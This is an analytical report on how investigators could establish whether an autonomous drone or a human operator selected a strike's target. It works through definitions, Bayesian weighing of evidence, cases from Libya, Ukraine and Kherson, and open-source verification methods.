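# How to verify whether a weapon selected its own target

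## What would have to be proved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no input from its operator during the engagement (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Weapons like it have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets small drones recognise vehicles, buildings and people, and governments have debated at the United Nations since 2014 which of these weapons to ban and which to regulate. Any such rule needs verification, which means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party keeps its obligations. For autonomous weapons, this requires establishing after an attack whether a person or the software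 chose what the weapon hit.

Consider an invented strike of a common kind. A small winged drone comes in low over a town, flies one wide circle above a fuel depot, turns, and dives into a storage tank beside the depot's office building. A bystander films the last eight seconds. Four different divisions of work between person and machine could lie behind that film:

- A pilot flew the drone to impact, watching the picture from its camera over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable and steering until it exploded.
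- A person picked the target and the machine steered the last stretch. The pilot flew as far as the depot and marked the tank on a screen, and software kept the drone pointed at the mark. This automatic steering onto a target that a person has already chosen is terminal guidance. In Ukraine the software locks on from about 1 kilometre in combat and from up to 2 in good conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank.
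- A person set coordinates. Someone entered the tank's position before launch, and the drone flew there by satellite navigation or by matching the ground below against stored pictures, without registering what stood at the spot.
- A person set an area or a type of object and the machine picked the object. The crew sent the drone to the district with software trained to recognise fuel tanks, and it struck the tank that the software ranked highest.

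The drone worked as an autonomous weapon system only in the last case, but the film fits all four. It may have circled because a pilot was looking around, because a pilot was waiting for a clear view to mark the tank, because a planner drew the turn into the route so that the drone would come in from the north, or because it was searching for a target. A twitch just before impact may come from a pilot's hand on the stick, a tracking program, a gust of wind or a new detection. You can't tell the class of weapon from the circling either. A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself in the attack, and it may be waiting for a pilot's order. The Israeli Harpy needs no such order. It flies to an area that its crew sets before launch, compares any radar emission it picks up with a stored library of enemy signatures, and dives on a match. It breaks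 off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact.

### Capability, setting and event

Reports that a weapon selected its own target tend to conflate three questions, although a yes to one does not settle the next: whether the weapon could select a target (capability), whether its crew had set it to do so (setting), and whether it did so in the attack in question (event).

The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, shows how a weapon's capabilities can differ from its settings. It can recognise types of target in its camera picture, but the pilot normally assigns each bomb its own target. According to Sari, Rafael says the user's policy determines whether a bomb may strike something else when it cannot find that target. Two air forces could therefore have different rules for the same bomb.

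The setting a crew chooses also does not prove what happened in a particular strike. A drone set to search for fuel tanks may find none and fall back on stored coordinates, or an operator with a working link may take over in the last seconds. In the best-known case before the war in Ukraine, a UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, used against retreating forces in Libya the year before, had a "fire, forget and find" capability. That describes the weapon but does not establish that a Kargu-2 found any particular victim in Libya unaided.

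Official definitions of autonomous weapons use different tests. The most influential set is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. This is a test of capability, so a weapon counts even if an operator is watching and can call it off. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapon systems by purpose, as those intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The same missile, unmodified, may pick among several ships if it is fired into a wider area. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need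 the same approval from senior officials as weapons that are always autonomous.

### What it means to select a target

There is little dispute about what "engage" means. The directive's glossary doesn't define it, but Sari reviewed the record of the UN talks and found no government that took engaging a target to mean anything other than attacking it, that is, directing violence at a person or an object.

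"Select" is harder. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group means a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class or a type such as one model of tank. So an operator who orders a strike on "that column" has selected the target, but if the order is to strike "any T-72 in this valley", the weapon makes the selection.

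Suppose the crew in the invented strike named the depot and the drone's software picked the tank beside the office. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports a similar case. According to Ukrainian findings, people sent the Russian drone of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia to a particular gas station, and it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, on its own. The directive supports either answer to the question of who selected the target. If the order meant "the tanks at this depot", the operator selected a discrete group and the drone only picked one member of it. If it meant "fuel tanks, around here", the operator named only a type of target, and the drone made the selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary of July 2026, raises the same problem in general terms,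 that the directive's categories may be too coarse for different kinds of target group. Those categories may also change soon, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Sari's solution is to treat selection as a series of steps instead of a single act. In NATO's planning process, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts then put candidates on a list, other staff check the intelligence behind each one, and reviewers decide whether it is a lawful military objective. A commander approves and ranks the remaining targets. Finally, in positive identification, the crew about to fire confirms that the target in front of them is the one on the list. Each stage leaves fewer candidates, and a machine could in principle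 take over any stage.

On this account, a weapon could do all of the narrowing, part of it, or none. Sari considers a weapon that does all of it unrealistic for now, because a drone has far less computing power and far fewer intelligence feeds than a headquarters. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does none of it. The weapons in dispute do part of it, with people choosing the category of target and the machine finding the individual one. Because people still do some of the selecting, the useful question is which filters they applied and which they left to the machine.

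Delegates at the UN talks have split over the same point, in a disagreement about what "select" means. On the broad reading, selecting includes the searching and recognising that lead up to the choice. On the narrow reading, it is only the choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted the broad reading in 2015, and by that standard a Phalanx selects the missiles it shoots at. Britain argued in 2018 that the gun only detects targets by parameters that its controller has set. The delegates' draft stopped listing "identify" as a separate function in May 2025, on the ground that "select" already covered it, but listed it again in December. Sari favours the broad reading, partly because the narrow one has a loophole that would let a person who rubber-stamps whatever the machine proposes formally count as the one who selects.

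Under Sari's account, evidence could settle the argument over the word "selected" in the depot case. It would have to show how many candidates remained when a person gave the last instruction, and what reduced them to one. If only the tank remained, a person selected it, but if six tanks, three lorries and a bus remained, the software selected the target, whatever the crew had named at the start.

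The side that launched the drone could fairly reply that the depot was the target and the tank was only the point of impact. Sari accepts a version of this argument, holding that a weapon is not selecting when it uses its sensors to hit a preselected target more accurately. The UN draft of 5 June 2026 likewise excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The reply holds if the drone would have struck the depot with or without a tank in view, but fails if it would have followed a similar tank across the road. Eight seconds of film cannot show which is true, because the film records only what the drone did on one approach, not what it would have done on another.

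The distinction also matters in law. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that what they are about to hit is a military objective. Lawyers call this "target verification", which is different from verifying afterwards how a target was selected. Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object, so it is not enough to know that rocket launchers are lawful targets. The attacker must also check that the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. A person or a machine has to make that match, and it is the step an investigator most needs to trace.

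Many governments and campaigners want meaningful human control, a proposed requirement that a person understand and decide on the use of force, not merely start the machine.

### Why nothing shows on the outside

A drone that finds its own target needs the same basic parts as one that a pilot flies to impact (an airframe, a motor, a camera and a warhead), plus a processor fast enough to analyse the picture. Terminal guidance needs such a processor too. In a demonstration outside Kyiv that the NZ Herald described in 2024, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy rode off down a dirt track on a motorcycle and a quadcopter followed. Until shortly before then, a person would have had to fly the quadcopter, but once it had locked on to the rider, software steered it using its own camera.

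The step from there to machine selection can be small. A typical recognition program takes each camera frame and returns a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a score for how well it matches. In terminal guidance, the operator picks one entry from the list by tapping the screen. In autonomous use, the program picks it by a rule, such as taking the highest-scoring "fuel tank" above some threshold. The code for tracking, steering and detonating can be the same in both modes. A crew could switch modes before each launch, and drones in the two modes would look the same in a photograph.

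Arms inspectors can verify uranium enrichment more easily than a changed setting on a drone. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, are also dual-use because they can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But a centrifuge hall is large and draws power, changing its output takes time, and the process sheds uranium particles whose composition shows how far the enrichment went. Inspectors can wipe a surface and send the cloth to a laboratory. A changed setting on a drone leaves at most data, inside a device that usually explodes and is controlled by the party with the most reason to hide it.

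### Weighing the evidence

Since no single observation is likely to settle the matter, an investigator needs a way of saying how far each one moves the answer. Bayes' rule does this, and its odds form is the simplest:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable machine selection was, relative to human selection, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the machine selected the target than if a human did.

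Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 drones striking a certain sector, pilots fly 60 to impact by radio, 20 use terminal guidance after a pilot marks the target by radio, 10 fly to preset coordinates and 10 select their own targets. The prior odds of machine selection are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Investigators then establish that the drone had no link to any operator. All 10 self-selecting drones lack a link, as do the 10 flying to preset coordinates, which are one ninth of the other 90. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1/9, or 9, and the posterior odds are 1 to 1. Ruling out a live pilot raises the probability of machine selection only from 10% to 50%, because the drone could equally have been flying to preset coordinates.

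How common self-targeting drones are in a sector matters as much as the evidence. If 19 drones in 100 fly to coordinates and only 1 picks its own target, the same discovery gives odds of 1 to 19, or a 5 percent chance, that the drone did so.

The likelihood ratios of two findings can't simply be multiplied when both findings rule out the same drones. If the drone also carried a computer able to recognise objects, that is a second finding. All 10 self-selecting drones have such a computer, as do all 20 with terminal guidance and 5 of the 10 on coordinates, which use it to navigate by pictures of the ground. Since 25 of the other 90 drones carry one, the computer alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 9 for the missing link and by 3.6 for the computer gives 3.6 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, because 10 of the drones with a computer and no link pick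 their own objects and 5 do not. The multiplication gives too high a figure because it counts the computer as evidence against 60 drones that the missing link had already ruled out. Press accounts that pile up suggestive details about one drone can make the same mistake.

Much of the best evidence would be files, such as videos and flight logs, which people can alter. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. An investigator can publish the hash on the day of collection without revealing the file's contents, and use it later to show that the file is still the same. Chain of custody is the documented record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection. Neither a hash nor a chain of custody helps if someone faked the file before it was collected. Suppose that in one of every twenty strikes where a person chose the target, someone would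 produce a log falsely showing machine selection. The likelihood ratio of such a log then cannot exceed 20, however detailed it is.

### Who needs the answer, and how surely

Courts set the highest standard of proof. Judges at the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant on "reasonable grounds to believe", but they convict only when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. No court puts a number on reasonable doubt. If the standard meant 95 percent certainty, the odds would have to reach 19 to 1, and an investigator who started at 1 to 9 would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. A prosecutor does not always need to prove that the weapon selected its own target, though. If a pilot steered it into a crowd, the case is about the pilot's intent. If the software chose the target, the case is about whoever set the area and the type of object to attack, and what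 that person knew. The court would judge attackers partly by how sure they had to be before firing. National manuals differ on this, as Sari shows. Norway's requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France's and Spain's require reasonable certainty.

A treaty body would be judging a government, so a pattern across many strikes may count for more than proof about one. If the treaty defines the banned weapon by what it "can" do, proof of that capability may be enough. Other governments, including those friendly to the accused, must be able to examine the evidence, so a secret intercept that convinces one intelligence service may be worth little.

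Journalists can publish an uncertain claim as long as they attribute it, as Kramer did with the Ukrainian officials' account. They need evidence good enough to make the claim worth reporting, and some check on sources who may have an interest in it.

An enemy needs the least proof, because it does not have to persuade anyone. An air-defence commander who suspects that incoming drones have no pilot only has to decide whether to spend less on jamming and more on guns. The change makes sense once the odds that the drones have no pilot exceed the harm of a needless change divided by the harm of failing to make a necessary one. If being unprepared is ten times as harmful, any odds above 1 to 10 are enough. In the invented sector, the prior odds of 1 to 9 exceed that before anyone has looked at a wreck.

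## Claims and denials by the parties

The first evidence about an attack is usually a statement, such as a minister's denial, a manufacturer's praise for its software, or a fleeing soldier's description of how the drone moved. Statements have likelihood ratios, just as wrecks and radio recordings do. If a government would deny an unlawful attack whether or not it carried one out, its denial is almost no evidence. For example, using invented numbers, a government might deny 95 of 100 true accusations and 99 of 100 false ones. The likelihood ratio of its denial is then 95/99, or about 0.96, which changes even odds on the accusation to 0.96 to 1.

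Some statements by the parties are more credible than others. Common-law courts mostly exclude second-hand testimony but make an exception for statements against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom tell lies that damage themselves. Detail also adds credibility if somebody can check it. A liar who names the date, the unit and the road is more likely to be contradicted than one who says only "recently, in the east". The speaker must also have been in a position to know. Ten articles that quote the same person provide no more evidence than one.

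### Libya, March 2020

On 27 March 2020 the prime minister of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked Tripoli the year before. Turkey supported the government with advanced weapons, including drones, and Haftar's units fell back, often in disarray. On 8 March 2021 the Panel of Experts monitoring the Security Council's sanctions on Libya described the pursuit of these units in a report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the passage.

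The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It counted the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions among the autonomous systems. The Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by STM, can be flown by a pilot or steer itself by machine vision. The panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, in effect the "fire, forget and find" capability that made the case famous.

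The panel did not write that a machine had killed people on its own decision, though many readers took the passage to mean that. The convoys were attacked by ordinary armed drones *or* by the autonomous systems, so no particular hit can be attributed to a Kargu-2. A munition that does not *require* a data link may still have had one, with a pilot watching the video. "Programmed" could mean that a crew had chosen the offline mode before launch, which would be evidence of the setting used, or only that STM had written software with such a mode, which would be evidence of capability. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd way to describe an attack by a weapon with no operator.

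The panel's remark about casualties, one paragraph later, seems to concern the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence vehicle. The experts wrote that the drones and autonomous systems together had been very effective against the Pantsirs, and continued: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". The phrase describes a Pantsir aiming by camera with its radar off, so the losses are most naturally the vehicles, perhaps with their crews. James Vincent of The Verge, in an otherwise careful article that Rešlová also reprints, took the casualties to be Haftar's troops. He did notice that the panel had not written outright that unsupervised machines killed anyone. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, made the same point in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

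The panel's evidence about how the drones were programmed is hard to judge. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, from a Turkish defence news site, says the panel kept its sources' names confidential. A reader can't tell whether those sources had launched the drones, supplied them or run from them, and each group would know different things. The panel was tracing foreign weapons in Libya, and the presence of a Kargu-2 there breached the arms embargo whichever mode the crew used, so the panel had little reason to exaggerate or to investigate the mode. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, criticises the report's "scant technical detail". It says the Kargu-2s may have carried out the whole attack themselves, telling one kind of target from another, or may have used their software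 only to lock on and follow, much as a heat-seeking missile does.

The press began to write about the passage at the end of May 2021. One headline read "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here", and several outlets suggested that this was the first time such a weapon had hunted people down. Specialists interviewed by reporters disagreed. Zak Kallenborn, an analyst who had helped bring the passage to public notice, thought that the panel "heavily implies" machine selection. Jack McDonald, of the war studies department at King's College London, accepted that a crew could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but said that nobody necessarily knew whether one had. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers had been firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to attribute any casualty to one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, whose view appears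 in an article from Utrecht University, thought that armies had used loitering munitions for years and that the only new thing was the panel's use of the label "lethal autonomous weapons".

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the story. According to TurDef, he said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," but added that Turkey never engages a target it has not determined with complete certainty, and that a person controls both the flight to the target and the final order.

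Demir's concession about capability makes his denial harder to believe. It is a statement against interest, but only a weak one, because his agency existed partly to promote Turkish weapons and an advanced drone is easier to sell. His denial is about policy, specifically how the Turkish armed forces give orders, but the panel attributed the offensive to the Libyan government's forces, and Turkish procedure may not have bound a Libyan crew. The embargo also gave him a reason to be guarded. His claim that a person controls even the flight to the target is the most useful part, because a radio recording of a Kargu-2 flying without a link would refute it.

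The two statements make it slightly more likely that some Kargu-2 in Libya selected its own victim than that a randomly chosen loitering munition did, because someone told the panel about an offline mode and the manufacturer's country agreed that such a mode was possible. Nothing in the public record links that mode to a particular attack or death.

### What makers promise

Much of what outsiders know about the Kargu-2 comes from STM, the company that sells it. STM advertises "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that let the drone attack moving or stationary targets, including vehicles and people. According to UNIDIR's commentary, the company has also claimed that the drone can tell targets apart by details as fine as facial features. The commentary argues that a contractor's marketing is no more trustworthy than a guilty government's assurance that a human was in control.

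A manufacturer's advertisement is some evidence that a weapon can select its own targets, because armies fly the drones they buy, and a maker whose product falls short of its advertised abilities risks losing the next order. The evidence is stronger when the buyers are experienced. But the advertisement is almost no evidence of whether a crew used that function on a given day, because the same brochure covers every drone the company ships.

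Another difficulty is that makers use "autonomous" for almost anything a pilot does not do by hand. The Ukrainian firm behind the GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries smaller attack drones towards the front, told UNITED24 Media that its software allows "engagement without GPS and without constant operator control". That could also describe terminal guidance, in which a pilot marks a truck on the screen and the drone steers itself to it. The firm also described drones that land, wait beside a road for a convoy and then attack it autonomously, which does sound like machine selection. It may have had a commercial reason to make these claims, since in the same interview it gave its monthly production capacity, subject to military contracts.

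Officials also call systems autonomous when a person selects the target. The Ukrainian news site prm.ua reported on an interceptor that Ukraine's government counts among its autonomous systems, and that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator picks the Shahed and gives the order to attack, and the interceptor does the rest, so it is not an autonomous weapon system.

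Some claims are too vague to check. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian companies that make AI drones, told NPR that a large lead in capability "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but did not say at what (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive and co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the magazine New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had once sent out drones to kill with no human involvement after launch. He was speaking at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The magazine published his account on 10 June, according to an Oxford Internet Institute notice that carries the magazine's headline, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

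*Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), from the special operations news site SOFX, describes a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which a crew launched ten quadcopters. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in roughly ten minutes to an area the crew had chosen, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. He said the crew had no connection to the drones and could not see any video. Afterwards pilots flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". It was a single test, and nobody repeated it on a larger scale.

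The launch crew knew what they had loaded and where they had sent it. The pilots who came later saw bodies and a truck. Nobody saw a drone find a target or hit one, because the drones sent no video and no other camera recorded a strike. The link between the ten drones and the dead men is therefore an inference, and other weapons could have killed the men because the area was an active front. To use invented numbers again, pilots might find fresh casualties of this sort 8 times in 10 if the drones had worked, and 3 times in 10 if all ten had crashed into empty fields. The finding would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A flight over the same ground just before the launch that showed the truck intact would have raised the ratio a good deal.

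Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, which a military unit carried out, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that his present company was not involved either, although he claimed first-hand knowledge of the project. He has therefore told the public what other people concluded from bodies they saw from the air.

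If the drones near Bakhmut killed soldiers, there is much less doubt than in Libya that the drones chose the victims themselves. They had no link, so no pilot could have marked the targets. Coordinates entered ten minutes before a strike might work against a parked truck, but they are a poor way to hit soldiers, who move. The drones' mode is clear if Kokhanovskyy's account of the launch is true, but it is uncertain whether they hit anything. In Libya, the convoys were certainly struck, but it is unclear which weapon struck them and in which mode.

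He stands to benefit from the claim that the prohibited mode worked, which bears on his credibility. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous attack in the final stage and require a person to verify the target, and he told New Scientist that he "would love to operate without that restriction". *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, published by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, reports his complaint that such limits have held the project back since the test. Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

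However, at his own embassy's event, he described an attack in which "everything it sees will be killed", which comes close to admitting that the drones could not tell a soldier from a farmer. The remark is weak as a statement against interest, because it embarrasses the unit that flew the test and the government, but hardly him. The modest result is better evidence for his account. He reported only a couple of soldiers and one truck from ten drones, and someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more.

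He says there were ten drones, and the distance and flight time he gives imply a speed of 18 to 30 kilometres an hour, which is slow but possible for a loaded quadcopter. The published versions don't give the day, the unit or the drone model. SOFX and Glavnoe both place the test during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations, which fits badly with his date. The big Ukrainian counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack, or the test may have been a year earlier than he remembered, and the unit's records would show which.

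Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and the defence ministry did not comment on the test, according to SOFX. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), thinks confirmation is unlikely, since Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons. Silence is therefore weak evidence either way, because the ministry would have kept quiet about a true story and might well have ignored a false one. In August, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, still described the claimant's statements as the only evidence that soldiers had died this way.

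Other outlets still repeated the story, and some changed its details. "A couple of soldiers" became two soldiers in Small Wars Journal and several in dev.ua. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* announced the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous weapon and changed the ten-minute flight to ten minutes of circling. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) states the killings as fact in its headline and says the drone maker confirmed them, although the drone maker made the claim first. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also uses the phrase "first confirmed". All five reports repeat one man's account, with some added errors, so they are not five independent sources.

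Claims of a "first" also need care. According to dev.ua, New Scientist also referred to reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones with AI were already finding and attacking targets unaided. Those reports described attacks only on vehicles, not infantry, but most military vehicles have someone inside.

### Fedorov and the strikes in Crimea

President Zelensky removed Mykhailo Fedorov as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026. In an interview with the New York Times on 31 July, Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Manufacturers had not started mass-producing it.

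Fedorov had been more guarded in office. In mid-June, a week after the New Scientist article, he told a Ukrainian broadcaster that "the next step" was cheap drones that would search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea* (2026) quotes him on 1 July crediting the growing campaign in Crimea to a "new technological stage of the war". He did not mention autonomy. His July statements are compatible with the earlier ones, because a weapon being tested can also be the next step. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026), which summarises the same interview, reports that he still placed independent attack in the next stage of the war.

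Fedorov is in some respects a better witness than Kokhanovskyy. As defence minister, he would have known about trials of a new weapon in his own campaign. He also limited his claim more than a salesman would have, and it contradicted, or at least embarrassed, a government whose official position is that a person verifies every target. But that government had just dismissed him, so he no longer answered for it. He told Kramer that if he moved to the private sector he would pick a company with a promising technology, and he gave this weapon as one example, so he may have been describing a future employer's product.

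The claim also contains little that can be checked. Kramer paraphrases it in one sentence that gives no date, target or number of drones, so the key phrase, that the drone "autonomously chooses targets", is the reporter's wording. The exact words would be useful because Ukrainian officials also use "autonomous" for an interceptor whose operator picks the target. The setting provides little evidence either. Ukraine's security service claimed at the start of July that five drones had hit aircraft hangars at the Saky airfield in Crimea, but a drone can hit a stationary hangar by flying to stored coordinates. A strike on a moving fuel lorry far behind the front, by a drone with no communications link, would be harder to explain that way.

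Fedorov's remark makes it more likely that Ukraine had a drone in 2026 that could select targets. It adds little support to Kokhanovskyy's account of 2024, which concerned different drones in a different place. An investigator who used each story to support the other would be confusing evidence that a drone could select targets with evidence that one did.

### What the side under attack says

People attacked by a drone may call it autonomous because the claim serves their interests, but many do so in good faith. A soldier who switches on a jammer and sees the drone keep coming may conclude that it has no pilot. However, the drone may be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, or a pilot may have marked the target before the jammer cut the link. Commanders who have lost a position may find the loss easier to excuse if they attribute it to a new kind of weapon.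 A government may also benefit from calling the drone autonomous if it wants more air defence from its allies or a ban on its enemy's weapons.

Russia has described a narrower use of AI. On 29 June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told war correspondents that Russian drones use AI for automatic lock-on and navigation, according to Vedomosti's *Белоусов* (2026). The report has "target recognition" in its headline but "automatic lock-on" in its summary. The difference can be between a machine that finds a tank and one that follows a tank somebody else has found. Belousov spoke a week before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, so he was not making excuses for it, and his statement carries somewhat more weight than a later denial would have. But he was describing what Russian drones generally do, and an experimental model could be an exception.

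Ukrainian officials attribute the three deaths in that strike to such a model. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) repeats the claim that these were the first such deaths, which is convenient for Kyiv after Kokhanovskyy's story about Ukrainian drones. Specialists had examined the drone's remains, so the attribution does not rest on the officials' word alone.

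## What video, timing and radio signals can show

Video and radio recordings often come from people who took no part in the attack, and investigators abroad can study them without anyone's permission. Residents film drones on their phones, and attackers publish pictures from their drones' cameras. The usual guide to working with such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). The UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced it with the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school and issued the final version in 2022.

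### From a clip to a finding

On 28 September 2024 Anastasia Pavlenko, aged 23, was cycling in Kherson, a southern Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. A quadcopter took off from a roof, followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) draws on two videos of the attack. Both came from the drone's own camera, and channels close to the Russian military had posted them on Telegram.

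Investigators first have to find such clips. OHCHR advises them to search with keywords in every relevant language, monitor a fixed list of accounts, and record what they did. The Human Rights Watch team went through the Telegram channels and picked out videos whose buildings and landscape looked like Kherson city.

Investigators should then preserve the footage, because platforms remove violent videos and owners delete them. For use in court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The investigator should also compute a hash of the file immediately, store one copy untouched and work only on duplicates. These steps don't show where the file had been before the investigator collected it. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" because a clip may have passed through private chats before anyone posted it.

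Analysts locate a clip by matching what it shows against satellite images and street-level photographs. In Pavlenko's case the landmark was the underpass at the Antonivka Bridge, and the munition fell about 50 metres short of it.

A reverse image search shows whether the clip was online before the supposed date, which exposes old footage under a new caption. Shadows then give the time of day, but only if the date is known, because a shadow of the same length falls at a different hour in June than in September. On 28 September the midday sun over Kherson is about 41 degrees above the horizon, so a lamp post 10 metres tall casts a shadow of about 11 metres. If the shadow in the film is 17 metres long, the sun was at 30 degrees, and the time was roughly two hours and forty minutes before or after midday. The shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon.

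Corroborating a video requires evidence from outside the file. Researchers interviewed Pavlenko, and her injuries matched the film. Human Rights Watch matched witnesses to Telegram videos in this way in eight cases. It calls a video "verified" only if its staff confirmed the location, the time and the context, and uses weaker words ("analyzed", "reviewed") when they confirmed less.

*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, seems to describe the same attack. The two accounts agree, but they probably rely on the same woman and the same channels, so they are weaker evidence than two separate witnesses would be. The Commission examined more than 300 videos of attacks around Kherson and established the location of 124. A later report by the Commission drew on 247 geolocated incidents,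 according to Euromaidan Press. The Commission could not check Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones in the same province because Russia gave it no access and answered none of its questions.

Work like this establishes place and time well, and often the type of weapon. The Commission recognised drones from the Chinese company DJI by their frames, by controllers and packaging shown in other posts, and by the layout of the symbols on the pilot's screen. For munitions, *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) points to the Open Source Munitions Portal, a database that analysts can compare with a fragment or fin in a picture.

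The place and time of a strike do not show which control mode the drone was in. The Commission had strong evidence for its conclusion that operators saw their victims over live video and chose them, but it relied largely on the type of drone and on posts in which the attackers' channels boasted of "our hunters". Identifying the model also identifies the control mode if the model has only one. A Kargu-2 has several, so an analyst who located a strike to the metre and dated it to the minute would still not know which one the crew had used. Some uncertainty remains even in the Kherson cases, because many DJI drones can follow a person by themselves once the pilot has marked that person on the screen. Software may have flown part of the 300 metres behind Pavlenko, although someone would still have chosen her.

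### Speed, scale and adaptation

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who drew attention to the Libya passage, proposes three signs that a machine is choosing its own targets: it reacts faster than a person could, there are more drones than people could fly, or the drones change their behaviour in response to events.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple flash of light, and a second or more to recognise a vehicle, decide to attack it and mark it on a screen. A phone that records 30 frames a second captures seven or eight frames in a quarter of a second, so a bystander's video can measure these delays. If a lorry comes out from behind a wall and the drone starts to turn towards it three frames later, the drone has responded in a tenth of a second, which is faster than any pilot can react.

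This measurement can easily mislead. The drone is higher up than the bystander and may have had the lorry in view for several seconds, or the pilot may have known that lorries use that gate. Terminal guidance also corrects the drone's path many times a second after a person has marked the target, so quick corrections during the dive show only that software was steering. The turn to measure is the one towards a *new* object. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a person chose the target either, since a programmer may have set the software to wait until it has recognised the object in fifty consecutive frames.

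A pilot flying by hand can control roughly one drone at a time. Terminal guidance raises that number because the pilot can mark a target and then turn to the next drone. If marking a target took 20 seconds, a hypothetical figure, one pilot could handle three arrivals a minute, and a hundred drones arriving within the same minute would need 34 pilots. An army could find 34 pilots, but coordinating them over one target would be hard, and Kallenborn thinks operators could not individually control hundreds of drones at once.

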